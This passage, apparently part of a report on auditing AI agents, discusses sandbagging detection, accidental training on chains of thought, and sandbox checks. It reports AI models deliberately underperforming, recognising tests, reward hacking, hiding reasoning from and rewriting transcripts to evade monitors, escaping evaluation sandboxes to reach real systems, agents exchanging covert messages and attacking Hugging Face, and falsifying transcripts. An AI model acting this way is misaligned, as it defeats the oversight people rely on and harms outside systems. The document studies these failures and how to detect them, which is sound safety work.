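*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an auditor. Another team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

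| Round | What the auditors could use | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, with five simpler models | transcripts and prompts | 40 person-hours | missed one sandbagger |
| Final, first phase | also the models' internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final, second phase | also further training of the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

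In the first phase of the final game, the auditors missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. They had relied too heavily on transcripts and prompts, in which the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, did better. They correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found the probe results hard to trust.

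The experiment doesn't give separate detection rates with and without the weights, because the auditors combined both kinds of evidence in the final game and the trial used easier models. The numbers are also too small for firm conclusions. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five models would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time. Taylor and colleagues say they can't offer any statistical guarantee.

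Further training gave the clearest result. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability on that test. Some harmless models improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. As with some backdoors, removing the behaviour was easier than detecting it. A developer who only needs to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. The researchers caution that a model with a built-in password may be easier to correct than one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

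### How much clean observation can change the odds

None of this makes observation worthless. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has some fault, and the fault would show on a fraction $q$ of tasks. After $n$ clean tasks, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the fault by $(1-q)^n$. For three million clean tasks this gives:

| How often the fault would show | Chance of the fault after three million clean tasks |
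|---|---|
| once in 100,000 tasks | less than one in a trillion |
| once in a million tasks | 0.55% |
| once in 10 million tasks | 7.6% |
| once in a billion tasks | 9.97% |

The record practically eliminates common faults and leaves very rare ones almost untouched. An undetectable backdoor belongs below the last row.

Test recognition sets a different limit on what clean results can show. Suppose there is an even chance that an agent with the fault would recognise every test of a certain kind and behave well in all of them. The faulty agent would then have at least a one-half probability of a clean result, so no number of these tests could do more than halve the odds of a fault, which lowers its probability from the earlier 10% to 5.3%. Five different kinds of test, each with an independent even chance of recognition, could lower it to 0.35%. Varied tests can therefore be much more informative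 than repeated ones. Observing real use may be better still, because the measured rates of test recognition are so low there, which is a reason to prefer the auditor's log to a laboratory test.

A strong prior can reduce the testing needed. Since a clean record contains little information, the result depends heavily on the prior, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that convenient assumptions about it risk "dangerously unsound reasoning". It recommends conservative Bayesian inference, which states only what the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor can justify only a probability $\theta$ that the system never fails. The worst case puts the rest of her belief just above the claimed limit $c$, so after $n$ clean tasks

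$$\Pr(p \le c) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-c)^n}$$

To be 95% sure that the agent fails less than once in a million tasks, she needs about 5.1 million clean tasks if $\theta$ is 10%, 2.9 million if it is 50%, and 750,000 if it is 90%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also says that high prior confidence can make the amount of testing feasible. But although 90% confidence that a program never fails may be reasonable for twenty lines of shutdown code, hardly anyone would claim it for a language model.

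A good history with similar products helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a company's last $n$ products all met their targets, and nothing else is known about its success rate, the next one will do so with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 92% after ten successes. This assumes that the new product is like the old ones.

They also give a formula for an observer who has no prior view of the system at all. After a clean period $t_0$, the chance of a further clean period $t$ is

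$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The chance that the record stays free of failures for as long again is one half. The chance is 91% for a further period a tenth as long, and 9% for one ten times as long. A company can use these odds to plan a gradual release. After a million clean tasks, it might allow 100,000 more before the next review, so that the amount of new use grows with the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a more careful version of this plan for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". This approach keeps the early risk small, but it does not protect against someone who already knows the trigger.

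## How can claims about training be checked?

Requirement 8 is the only requirement about the coding agent's past rather than its current state. It is met if the grader never received the agent's chain of thought during training. Suppose the company trains the model twice, from the same starting weights and with the same random choices, using a grader that is a short program that only runs tests on the model's answers. In the first run, the grader receives only the answers. In the second, a programming error also sends it the reasoning, which it ignores. Both runs produce the same scores and therefore the same weights. Only the first run meets requirement 8, so no test of the finished model can show whether the requirement was met. The evidence has to come from the training code, its configuration and its logs.

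The error in this example did no harm. Requirement 8 addresses the concern that a grader that marks down certain thoughts can teach a model to stop writing them. This can happen only if the reasoning reaches the grader, changes some scores, and through those scores changes how the model reasons. Reviewers can use good records to check whether the reasoning reached the grader, but they have to measure whether it changed the model, and a measurement can miss a small effect.

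### Anthropic's exposed chains of thought

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that, as before, it had not trained on the model's chain of thought. Two months later, Anthropic reported an exception in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A technical error had let the reasoning affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). All the affected episodes involved a simulated user who asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and most came late in training.

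Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error in April 2026. The model was trained on many simulated tasks, each with its own scoring code, and in some of them that code could read the model's reasoning. This affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentage for either.

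The passages that disclose the two errors omit how they were found and when either error began or ended. Anthropic also removed some text near the April disclosure to protect its intellectual property. The larger error was present during the training of Opus 4.6 and still present during the training of Mythos Preview, which gives a rough idea of how long it lasted. The Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026, mentions only the smaller error, so its account was incomplete, presumably because nobody had yet noticed the larger one.

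Redwood Research, an AI-safety research organisation, criticised these lapses in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post adds an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, in which oversight also had access to the reasoning. That case seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all, rather than from a bug.

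Anthropic doesn't know how much the larger error affected Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. When the reasoning was long, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6's reasoning mentioned the side task in 26% of cases, down from 74% for Opus 4.5.

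Exposure to graders could have caused such changes, but Anthropic suggested two other possible causes for Opus 4.6: the model had learned from earlier models' reasoning, and it sometimes wrote text resembling its reasoning in its answers, which graders do read. The test results can't show which explanation is right.

Another test is even less useful for checking claims about training. Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview hides information in the wording of its reasoning, for example by using a numbered list to mean one thing and a bulleted list another. It trained one copy of the base model on 9,000 of an earlier version's solutions to mathematics problems, and another copy on paraphrases of them. The two copies did about equally well, so the exact wording probably carried little hidden information. But a model that had learned to leave a thought out would also pass, and Anthropic cautions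 that the result doesn't show that the model writes down everything a monitor would need.

Commenters on the Alignment Forum version of Redwood's post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, disagreed about whether exposing the model's reasoning during scoring changed any scores. One argued that it didn't, because scoring an office task means checking whether the model completed it, whatever the model was thinking. Another replied that a model used as a grader would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat, even if its instructions mentioned only the task. The reply seems stronger, because Anthropic reported that in some cases preference models, which are trained to score answers by how good people would find them, received the reasoning, and that this would have applied some supervision to it. The first commenter may well be right about episodes that a simple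 program scored.

### OpenAI's scan of past runs

OpenAI found a similar fault in 2026. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought, ran it over past training runs, and found that some graders for recent models had received the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (the full records of individual attempts).

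OpenAI investigated whether this had done damage and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. A "monitorability score", which measures how useful the chain of thought is to a monitor, also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

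Redwood Research's reviewer accepts that these results rule out a huge effect, but describes a smaller one that they would miss. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories the model mentions a goal of gaining power, and that the grader gives a lower score in those trajectories only. Over the course of training, the model learns not to mention the goal. Its reasoning is otherwise unchanged, so the monitorability score stays the same. The share of all trajectories involved is

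$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review itself prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is the product of 1.5% and 1%.)

The 1% comes from a footnote about how precisely OpenAI measured the graders. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. If that slight difference in prompts changes 3% of the scores, this comparison would not reveal a further 1% caused by the reasoning.

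Even such small fractions could matter, because the training run was so large. The reviewer guesses that it may have involved ten trillion tokens, which would make 1.5 in 10,000 equal to 1.5 billion tokens and 1.5 in 100,000 equal to 150 million. The reviewer thinks 1.5 billion tokens is plausibly more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability. Correcting the multiplication makes the argument ten times weaker for the 0.1% scenario but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI has not published the size of the run. The argument also assumes that a weak pressure on many trajectories has the same effect as a strong pressure on proportionally fewer, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence either way.

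OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, for instance to make it more confident. The amounts of training it tried didn't change the properties it measured, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model. The reviewer finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but thinks that rare mentions of bad goals might disappear faster than a confident tone appears.

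Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI. The investigation removed 80% of the extra concern that the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. The reviewer sees perhaps a 3% chance that the training taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similar things. Even if it did, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The main harm would be losing earlier evidence that the model had bad goals.

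### Uninformative reasoning without any exposure

The same reviewer thinks companies and activists could focus too much on accidental exposure. Training on older models' outputs can pass on their reasoning patterns, and rewarding only the answer can also change the reasoning that comes before it.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested the effect of rewarding only the answer. They trained three open models on tasks in which the reward contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded only answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people liked equally, and got a higher reward for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it had to write a correct program, but was rewarded only if the program passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained copies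 of the models with rewards that matched the instructions.

The graders in these experiments scored only outputs, so every run met requirement 8. The models with the faulty rewards still broke the instructions in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. On the first task, a model could reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times as much. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a similar effect in two of its training environments, and a worse one when the reward also depended on the monitor.

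So if the auditor finds that an agent's reasoning is a poor guide to its actions, she can't conclude that the company broke requirement 8. And even if she has proof that the company met requirement 8, the reasoning may still be a poor guide.

### When behaviour did reveal the fault

Observed behaviour can sometimes lead investigators to a fault in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to count such mentions. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 used such words even more.

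The investigators then found that the "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could choose, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

That pointed to the training for this personality, so OpenAI used its training records to compare outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI suggests that later training on the model's own outputs reinforced it. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit.

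This investigation succeeded because the fault added a word that anyone could count and compare with its use in earlier models. A grader that penalises certain thoughts removes them instead, and nobody can count the thoughts a model would otherwise have written. Even in the goblin case, the investigators could only learn where to look from the model's behaviour, and they needed the recorded outputs and scores to identify the reward.

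### Reading what the grader received

The most direct check of requirement 8 is to read the grader's inputs. Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random inputs would probably have exposed Anthropic's larger error, if the reader knew that they shouldn't contain reasoning. A random sample is less likely to reveal an error that affected fewer episodes.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance of finding one in 100 | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
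|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Random sampling would therefore have been a poor way to find the smaller error. Such errors tend to be in the code of particular environments, so reading a few inputs from each environment, including those used only late in training, would probably work better. The post estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a process to prevent most such errors would take a couple of person-weeks to set up. The post describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as speculation.

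They also suggest a test that a computer can run on many episodes. It changes the reasoning, leaves the rest of the attempt alone, and checks whether the score changes. If $R(q, a, c)$ is the score for task $q$, answer $a$ and chain of thought $c$, the test looks for a case where

$$R(q, a, c) \neq R(q, a, c')$$

This is the same comparison as for requirement 6, with the chain of thought in place of Ben's record. It is easier here because the company can run a grader as often as it likes. But the test only detects whether the reasoning influences the grader, so a grader that receives the reasoning and ignores it would pass. A grader that reacts only to mentions of power-seeking would also pass, unless some version of the reasoning contains one.

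An automatic scan like OpenAI's can cover every recorded input instead of a sample. A simple scanner could search each grader input for passages copied from the same episode's reasoning. It would miss summaries and paraphrases, so a clean result would be evidence only against the forms of exposure that the scanner recognises.

### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

The company can also write the training code so that this mistake is hard to make, for example by storing each attempt as an object with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer.

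```
1  attempt = model.run(task)
2  item    = GraderInput(task, attempt.answer)
3  score   = grade(item)
```

The function `grade` accepts only a `GraderInput`, which has no field for reasoning. If a programmer passes the whole attempt to `grade`, a type checker (a tool that checks, without running the program, that each value has its declared type) rejects the program before training starts. The reasoning also needs its own type, or a programmer could put it in the answer field by mistake. The labels that tracked web text to the recipient of a message can also track reasoning to the grader, with the reasoning as the untrusted source and `grade` in place of `send`.

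Types don't stop scoring code from opening a file that contains the whole transcript. The company can prevent this by running graders under an account without permission to read stored reasoning, but it then has to trust whoever administers the accounts.

Neither measure helps if the model writes its thoughts in the answer. One author at Redwood Research guesses that this puts more pressure on the reasoning of Anthropic's models than the accidents did, because the models don't strongly distinguish between the two fields. The company still meets requirement 8 as written, since the grader received only answers. A stricter version would need someone to judge which parts of an answer are reasoning.

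### Signed records and replay

So far, the auditor has had to assume that the company's records are genuine. A company that discovers an embarrassing error could delete the evidence before she arrives, though cryptography can make this harder.

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same fingerprint. To build a hash tree, a company computes a fingerprint for each record, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) applies this to training data. The company gives the verifier the tree, and the verifier later chooses which batches to examine. The company must then produce those batches, and their fingerprints won't match the tree if the company has changed them since. It can keep the other data private.

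For requirement 8, the records would have to include every grader input. With a billion inputs, the auditor could check one against the final fingerprint using only about 30 other fingerprints. She should receive the final fingerprint before she chooses her sample, or the company could prepare a clean record to suit her choice. A digital signature on the fingerprint also shows who vouched for the record. But the signature would still be valid if the logging code left out the reasoning and made the record false.

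Replay tests whether a record could have produced the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, uses the term "training transcript" for the settings of a run (including the random seed), its data in order, and snapshots of the weights along the way. These nearly determine the final weights. If $W_k$ is one snapshot and $D_k$ the data used before the next, a verifier with the settings $M$ can check whether

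$$\mathrm{Train}(W_k, D_k, M) \approx W_{k+1}$$

Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, so it is unworkable as a routine check. A dishonest company might also construct a false training transcript that leads to exactly the same final weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines low-compute tests of the whole training transcript with replay of selected segments. One test checks whether a model snapshot matches the data listed for its segment better than it matches randomly chosen training data. If it doesn't, the verifier looks at more data, and may replay the segment or reject the transcript. The verifier also replays some randomly chosen segments. The paper reports that this combination catches all the attacks then known from earlier work on false transcripts, but the protocol may miss new ones.

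Checking a training run by replaying a random sample of its segments can take little computation. If 8% of a run's 10,000 segments are false, replaying 36 at random gives a 95% chance of including a false one and takes less than 0.4% of the original computation. A sample this small would almost certainly miss a single false segment.

To check requirement 8, the auditor has to rerun the grader on its recorded inputs as well as replay the updates to the weights. Those updates depend on the scores, so a replay that starts from the recorded scores reproduces the weights whatever the grader received. If the log omits reasoning that raised or lowered a score, the rerun should produce a different score, but it won't reveal omitted reasoning that never affected a score.

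| Check | What a clean result supports | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample of grader inputs | exposure was absent or rare | that the log is complete and the sample random |
| Changing the reasoning and rescoring | the changes she tried don't affect scores | that training used this grader |
| Types and permissions | the code can't pass on anything labelled as reasoning | the labels, the administrators, and that training used this code |
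| Automatic scan | no recorded input contains a form of exposure that the scanner recognises | the scanner and the log |
| Signed records | nobody has altered the records since the signature | whoever wrote the records |
| Replay of segments | the recorded data and settings produce the recorded weights in those segments | the record of what the grader received |

### The training log as a trace

A training log is a trace of the training pipeline, not of the agent. If the log records each call to a grader along with its input, requirement 8 becomes the simple safety property that no such input contains the reasoning. A monitor could enforce this property by blocking any call that would violate it. The requirement is hard to check only when the auditor observes the finished agent rather than its training.

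Requirement 8 is in one way easier to settle than requirement 1. While the agent is running, a clean log is inconclusive for requirement 1 because a later event could still violate it. Training has ended, so no later event can violate requirement 8, and the verdict is "satisfied" if the log is complete and contains no exposure.

Checking where a piece of text went is also easier than judging what the model did in training, because a search for copied reasoning doesn't require deciding whether the model was cheating. Anthropic tested its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue, but it was unreliable on others, such as a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. When Mythos Preview could rewrite the transcripts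 up to 50 times with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue.

The auditor still has to know which programs count as graders and which training runs the requirement covers. Anthropic says that filters that could read the reasoning selected some of the transcripts Mythos Preview learned to imitate. These filters didn't score attempts during reinforcement learning, so requirement 8 as worded would allow them, although they too can favour reasoning that looks harmless. The transcripts came from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models whose training did discourage harmful content in their reasoning. If the company wants requirement 8 to cover a model's predecessors, it also needs their logs.

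## How can runtime checks and code review cover each other's gaps?

The auditor can review the network settings for requirement 9 (the coding agent's sandbox has no route to the internet), but her conclusion holds for the running sandbox only if the sandbox uses those settings and everything around it works as she assumes. A monitor can check many of these assumptions while the agent runs, but a clean log can't prove that no route exists.

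### Writing the assumptions down

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed a way to connect the two kinds of evidence. He starts from the assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He suggests that engineers write the steps of this argument as theorems of the form

$$A_1, \dots, A_n,\; S \;\vdash\; R$$

where $S$ is the design, $R$ is the requirement, and $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the assumptions under which $R$ follows from $S$. Engineers can then ask what evidence supports each assumption, what could make it false, and what would happen if it were. They can also monitor some of the assumptions while the system runs.

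For requirement 9, suppose that $S$ is the approved network settings, which let the sandbox contact only the language model and an internal server that supplies software packages. The argument then needs at least three assumptions:

- $A_1$: the running sandbox uses the approved settings.
- $A_2$: the package server never relays the sandbox's traffic to the internet.
- $A_3$: the software that enforces the settings has no flaw that a program in the sandbox could use to get around them.

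A script can check $A_1$ at any moment. $A_2$ and $A_3$ are harder to check, because they could fail through a flaw that nobody has found yet. But a program that exploits such a flaw to reach the internet has to send traffic, and a monitor in the right place can detect that traffic.

Rushby thought monitoring the detailed requirements of a critical program would add little, because developers already test those thoroughly. He expected most failures to come from violated assumptions, whether because of oversights, circumstances nobody had anticipated, or surroundings that changed while the software stayed the same.

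### Evaluations with an open connection

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers on simulated networks, some of which an outside partner built. According to its prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and the partner had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration left the internet reachable.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models got into the real systems of three organisations while trying to complete cybersecurity exercises. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection until July 2026, when Anthropic reviewed its transcripts after a similar incident at OpenAI. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

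The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have had internet access. An AI agent that helped search for the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Anthropic found that set in August, and in it a fourth incident, from January (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. The false assumption had therefore lasted for about six months, over many thousands of runs.

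Anthropic names several checks that could have exposed the problem sooner, including testing every path to the internet before an evaluation, monitoring the logs in real time, and reading the network logs more thoroughly. Testing beforehand looks like the least work, since one attempted connection from the right machine would have succeeded. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concedes that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration.

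The prompt made the problem worse by giving the models the same false assumption. They treated real systems as part of the exercise, and one kept doing so despite strong evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a misconfigured network leaves the internet reachable, the old wording becomes false, but the new wording still tells the model not to use it.

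Anthropic also tested which of its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions in real time reliably caught them. A set of monitors that read chains of thought after the run would have missed the most serious case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An alarm on the network connection doesn't have this weakness, because it checks the traffic itself rather than the model's interpretation of it.

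### Agents that could leave each other messages

OpenAI ran similar tests in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents. The agents installed software from an internal package server instead of from public sites. All of them could reach this server, and many used the same credentials.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened in July 2026. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the package server, which its makers had apparently not designed to keep users apart. Some agents exploited an unknown flaw in the server to reach the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

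So $A_2$ was false at OpenAI. The assumption that agents can't communicate with each other, which requirement 9 doesn't mention, was also false. A reviewer could have tested this second assumption before any evaluation by leaving a harmless marker on the server from one sandbox and looking for it from another.

OpenAI had warnings from its running systems too. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were passing messages through the server. On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A week later the server went down under the load, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the paths involved and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day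 the agents had found a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended.

Nobody at Anthropic was watching for violations. People at OpenAI saw several, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise what the messages meant. A written list of assumptions might have helped. If it had included "agents can't communicate", the alert of 27 June would have contradicted the safety argument for the whole evaluation, and OpenAI could have decided in advance that such a contradiction would stop the run. Rushby allows for milder responses, such as logging the violation and waiting for clearer signs of trouble, because the current run may not depend on the assumption. That seems too mild for a sandbox whose only purpose is to contain the agent.

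METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. The record used to check a sandbox should therefore come from equipment outside it. (METR's own figures are rough, because the transcripts were so long that it left much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.)

### Checks for the sandbox

The company with the coding agent could check its sandbox in four ways.

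- Before each run, a script compares the running settings with the approved version and refuses to start if they differ.
- Another script tries to connect to outside addresses that the company controls, from every machine the agent can reach. Every attempt should fail.
- A third script leaves a marker in one sandbox and searches for it from another.
- During the run, equipment outside the sandbox blocks all traffic except to a short approved list, and raises an alarm at any other attempt.

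The table gives a judgement, based on the companies' own accounts, of which checks would have exposed each problem.

| Check | Anthropic's evaluations | OpenAI's package server |
|---|---|---|
| Compare running and approved settings | yes, if both companies had approved the same settings | no, because the server was part of the intended design |
| Attempt an outside connection | yes | no, because the network controls blocked direct connections |
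| Search for another sandbox's marker | not relevant | yes, for the messages |
| Alarm on unexpected traffic | yes | only if it also covered traffic leaving the server |

Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to block all outside connections except to the model's own interface. It also asks them to have the tested model look for weaknesses, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Such a test might have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's server, but only if the model had found it.

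The traffic alarm has an advantage over a monitor for consent because it requires no interpretation. There should be no unexpected connections, so a person can look into every one that occurs. The package server needs a narrower rule because it has to contact the internet. The company could let it fetch only named packages from named sites. The company should also set off the alarm on purpose from time to time, because an alarm that has been silent for a year may be broken.

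### Assumptions that no monitor can check

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. Rushby traces the incident to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit had restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but its restart procedure assumed that at most one would be. Monitoring this assumption directly wasn't feasible because it would have required knowing which accelerometers were faulty, and Rushby remarks that fault tolerance would be easy if engineers could always detect that.

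Rushby's alternative is to check whether the program is behaving as usual. The monitor has a model of normal behaviour, such as a list of which steps can follow which, and raises an alarm when the program departs from it. In computer security, engineers often build such a model by static analysis of the program. This works because a virus changes the program after the model is built. Here the fault is in the original program, so a model built from its code would include the same mistaken assumption, and the faulty behaviour would look normal. He therefore recommends building the model from the program's behaviour during testing, when developers would have noticed and fixed any faults that appeared.

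An alarm can then mean either a real fault or a situation that nobody tested. Flight software is tested so thoroughly that untested situations should be uncommon. A coding agent gets new kinds of task every day, so a monitor on its general behaviour would raise many alarms that don't indicate faults. The network traffic from its sandbox should vary much less, so it is a better place to look for anomalies.

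### Dividing one requirement between proof and monitoring

So far a person has decided which parts of a requirement to review and which to monitor. Della Monica and Francalanza, in *Pushing runtime verification to the limit*, try to do this by calculation. They use a logic that describes what a system can do from each state, including actions that it doesn't take in a particular run. Their small example is

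$$\langle a\rangle\big(\langle b\rangle\,\mathrm{tt} \;\lor\; [c]\,\mathrm{ff}\big)$$

It requires that the system can perform action $a$ and reach a state where it either can perform $b$ or can't perform $c$. If $a$ is "start a trial run", $b$ is "undo the changes" and $c$ is "delete a file", the coding agent must be able to start a trial run in which it either can undo its changes or can't delete files.

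A monitor can't handle the requirement in this form, but there is an equivalent one:

$$\langle a\rangle\langle b\rangle\,\mathrm{tt} \;\;\lor\;\; \langle a\rangle[c]\,\mathrm{ff}$$

The requirement is that the agent can start a trial run in which it can undo its changes, or one in which it can't delete files. If the monitor records the start of a trial run and then an undo, the first half is true, and so is the whole requirement. Ten thousand trial runs without a deletion don't prove the second half, because the agent may have been able to delete files but done something else. Model checking, which examines every possible behaviour, can settle the second half before deployment. This might mean checking whether the delete tool is available in trial mode.

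If the company proves the right half first, it needs no monitor. If correctness is desirable but not essential, it can instead start with a monitored pilot and attempt the proof only if the monitor has detected no undo.

Some requirements have two parts, and the company has to establish both. A monitor can only refute the part it checks. Under Requirement 9, for example, the approved settings must contain no route, and the running sandbox must never depart from those settings.

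Splitting a formula by hand is error-prone. For example, "the agent can start a trial run in which it can undo changes and can't delete files" isn't the same as two claims about trial runs, because a different trial run could satisfy each. Della Monica and Francalanza avoid such mistakes by translating the formula into a graph, finding the largest part that a monitor could confirm, and translating that part back into a formula.

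The method works only for formulas without recursion, which can describe only a limited number of steps. A rule that must hold throughout a run of any length, such as "the sandbox never contacts the internet", needs recursion. For most of the coding agent's requirements, someone still has to make and justify the split.

### A learned controller with a verified fallback

Engineers can also divide the system instead of the requirement. In run-time assurance, an unverified learned controller operates under a monitor, and a switch transfers control to a simpler fallback if the monitor detects a problem. The monitor, switch and fallback are conventional software, so engineers can verify them in the usual ways.

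Let $G$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The switch has to follow the rule

$$\text{permit action } u \text{ in state } s \;\text{ only if }\; \mathrm{Next}(s, u) \subseteq G$$

where $\mathrm{Next}(s, u)$ is the set of states that the action could lead to. If the system starts in $G$ and the engineers have worked out $G$ and $\mathrm{Next}$ correctly, it stays safe whatever the learned controller proposes.

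*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies this idea to an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer. The monitor and switch follow an aviation standard, ASTM F3269, which treats all of the network's output as untrusted.

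He and Schumann compared two networks in a flight simulator. One was good overall but slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the line. The other did better on that side but made substantial errors when the aircraft was far out on the opposite side. In full runs down the runway, both kept the aircraft on course well enough because the controller tolerated their errors. An assessor who looked only at the networks would have been too pessimistic. They also found a gap in a training set, which covered normal taxiing from the start of the runway but no cases of an aircraft entering halfway along.

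Their monitor uses these results. If the active network no longer meets the requirements, the monitor checks whether the other one would do better in the current conditions and, if so, switches to it. If neither is good enough, the fallback takes over, with some restrictions on what the aircraft can do. The monitor and switch need far less computing power than the network.

A late alarm is the most obvious way the safety argument can fail. Suppose the aircraft is drifting sideways at 2 metres per second. The monitor takes one second to react, and the fallback then needs three seconds to bring the drift steadily to zero. The aircraft moves 2 metres before the switch and 3 metres after it, for a total of 5 metres. If the problem starts 6 metres from the runway's edge, the fallback stops the drift with a metre to spare. If it starts 4 metres from the edge, the aircraft leaves the runway even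 though the monitor, the switch and the fallback all worked as designed. The alarm threshold therefore has to allow for the slowest reaction and the fastest drift, which means more false alarms.

The monitor also has no access to the aircraft's true position. It relies on signals from the network, the navigation system and the aircraft, so an error that affects all of them could go undetected. Switching controllers also carries risks. He and Schumann require that the handover not jolt the aircraft in a way that could damage it, and that the system not switch back and forth between controllers.

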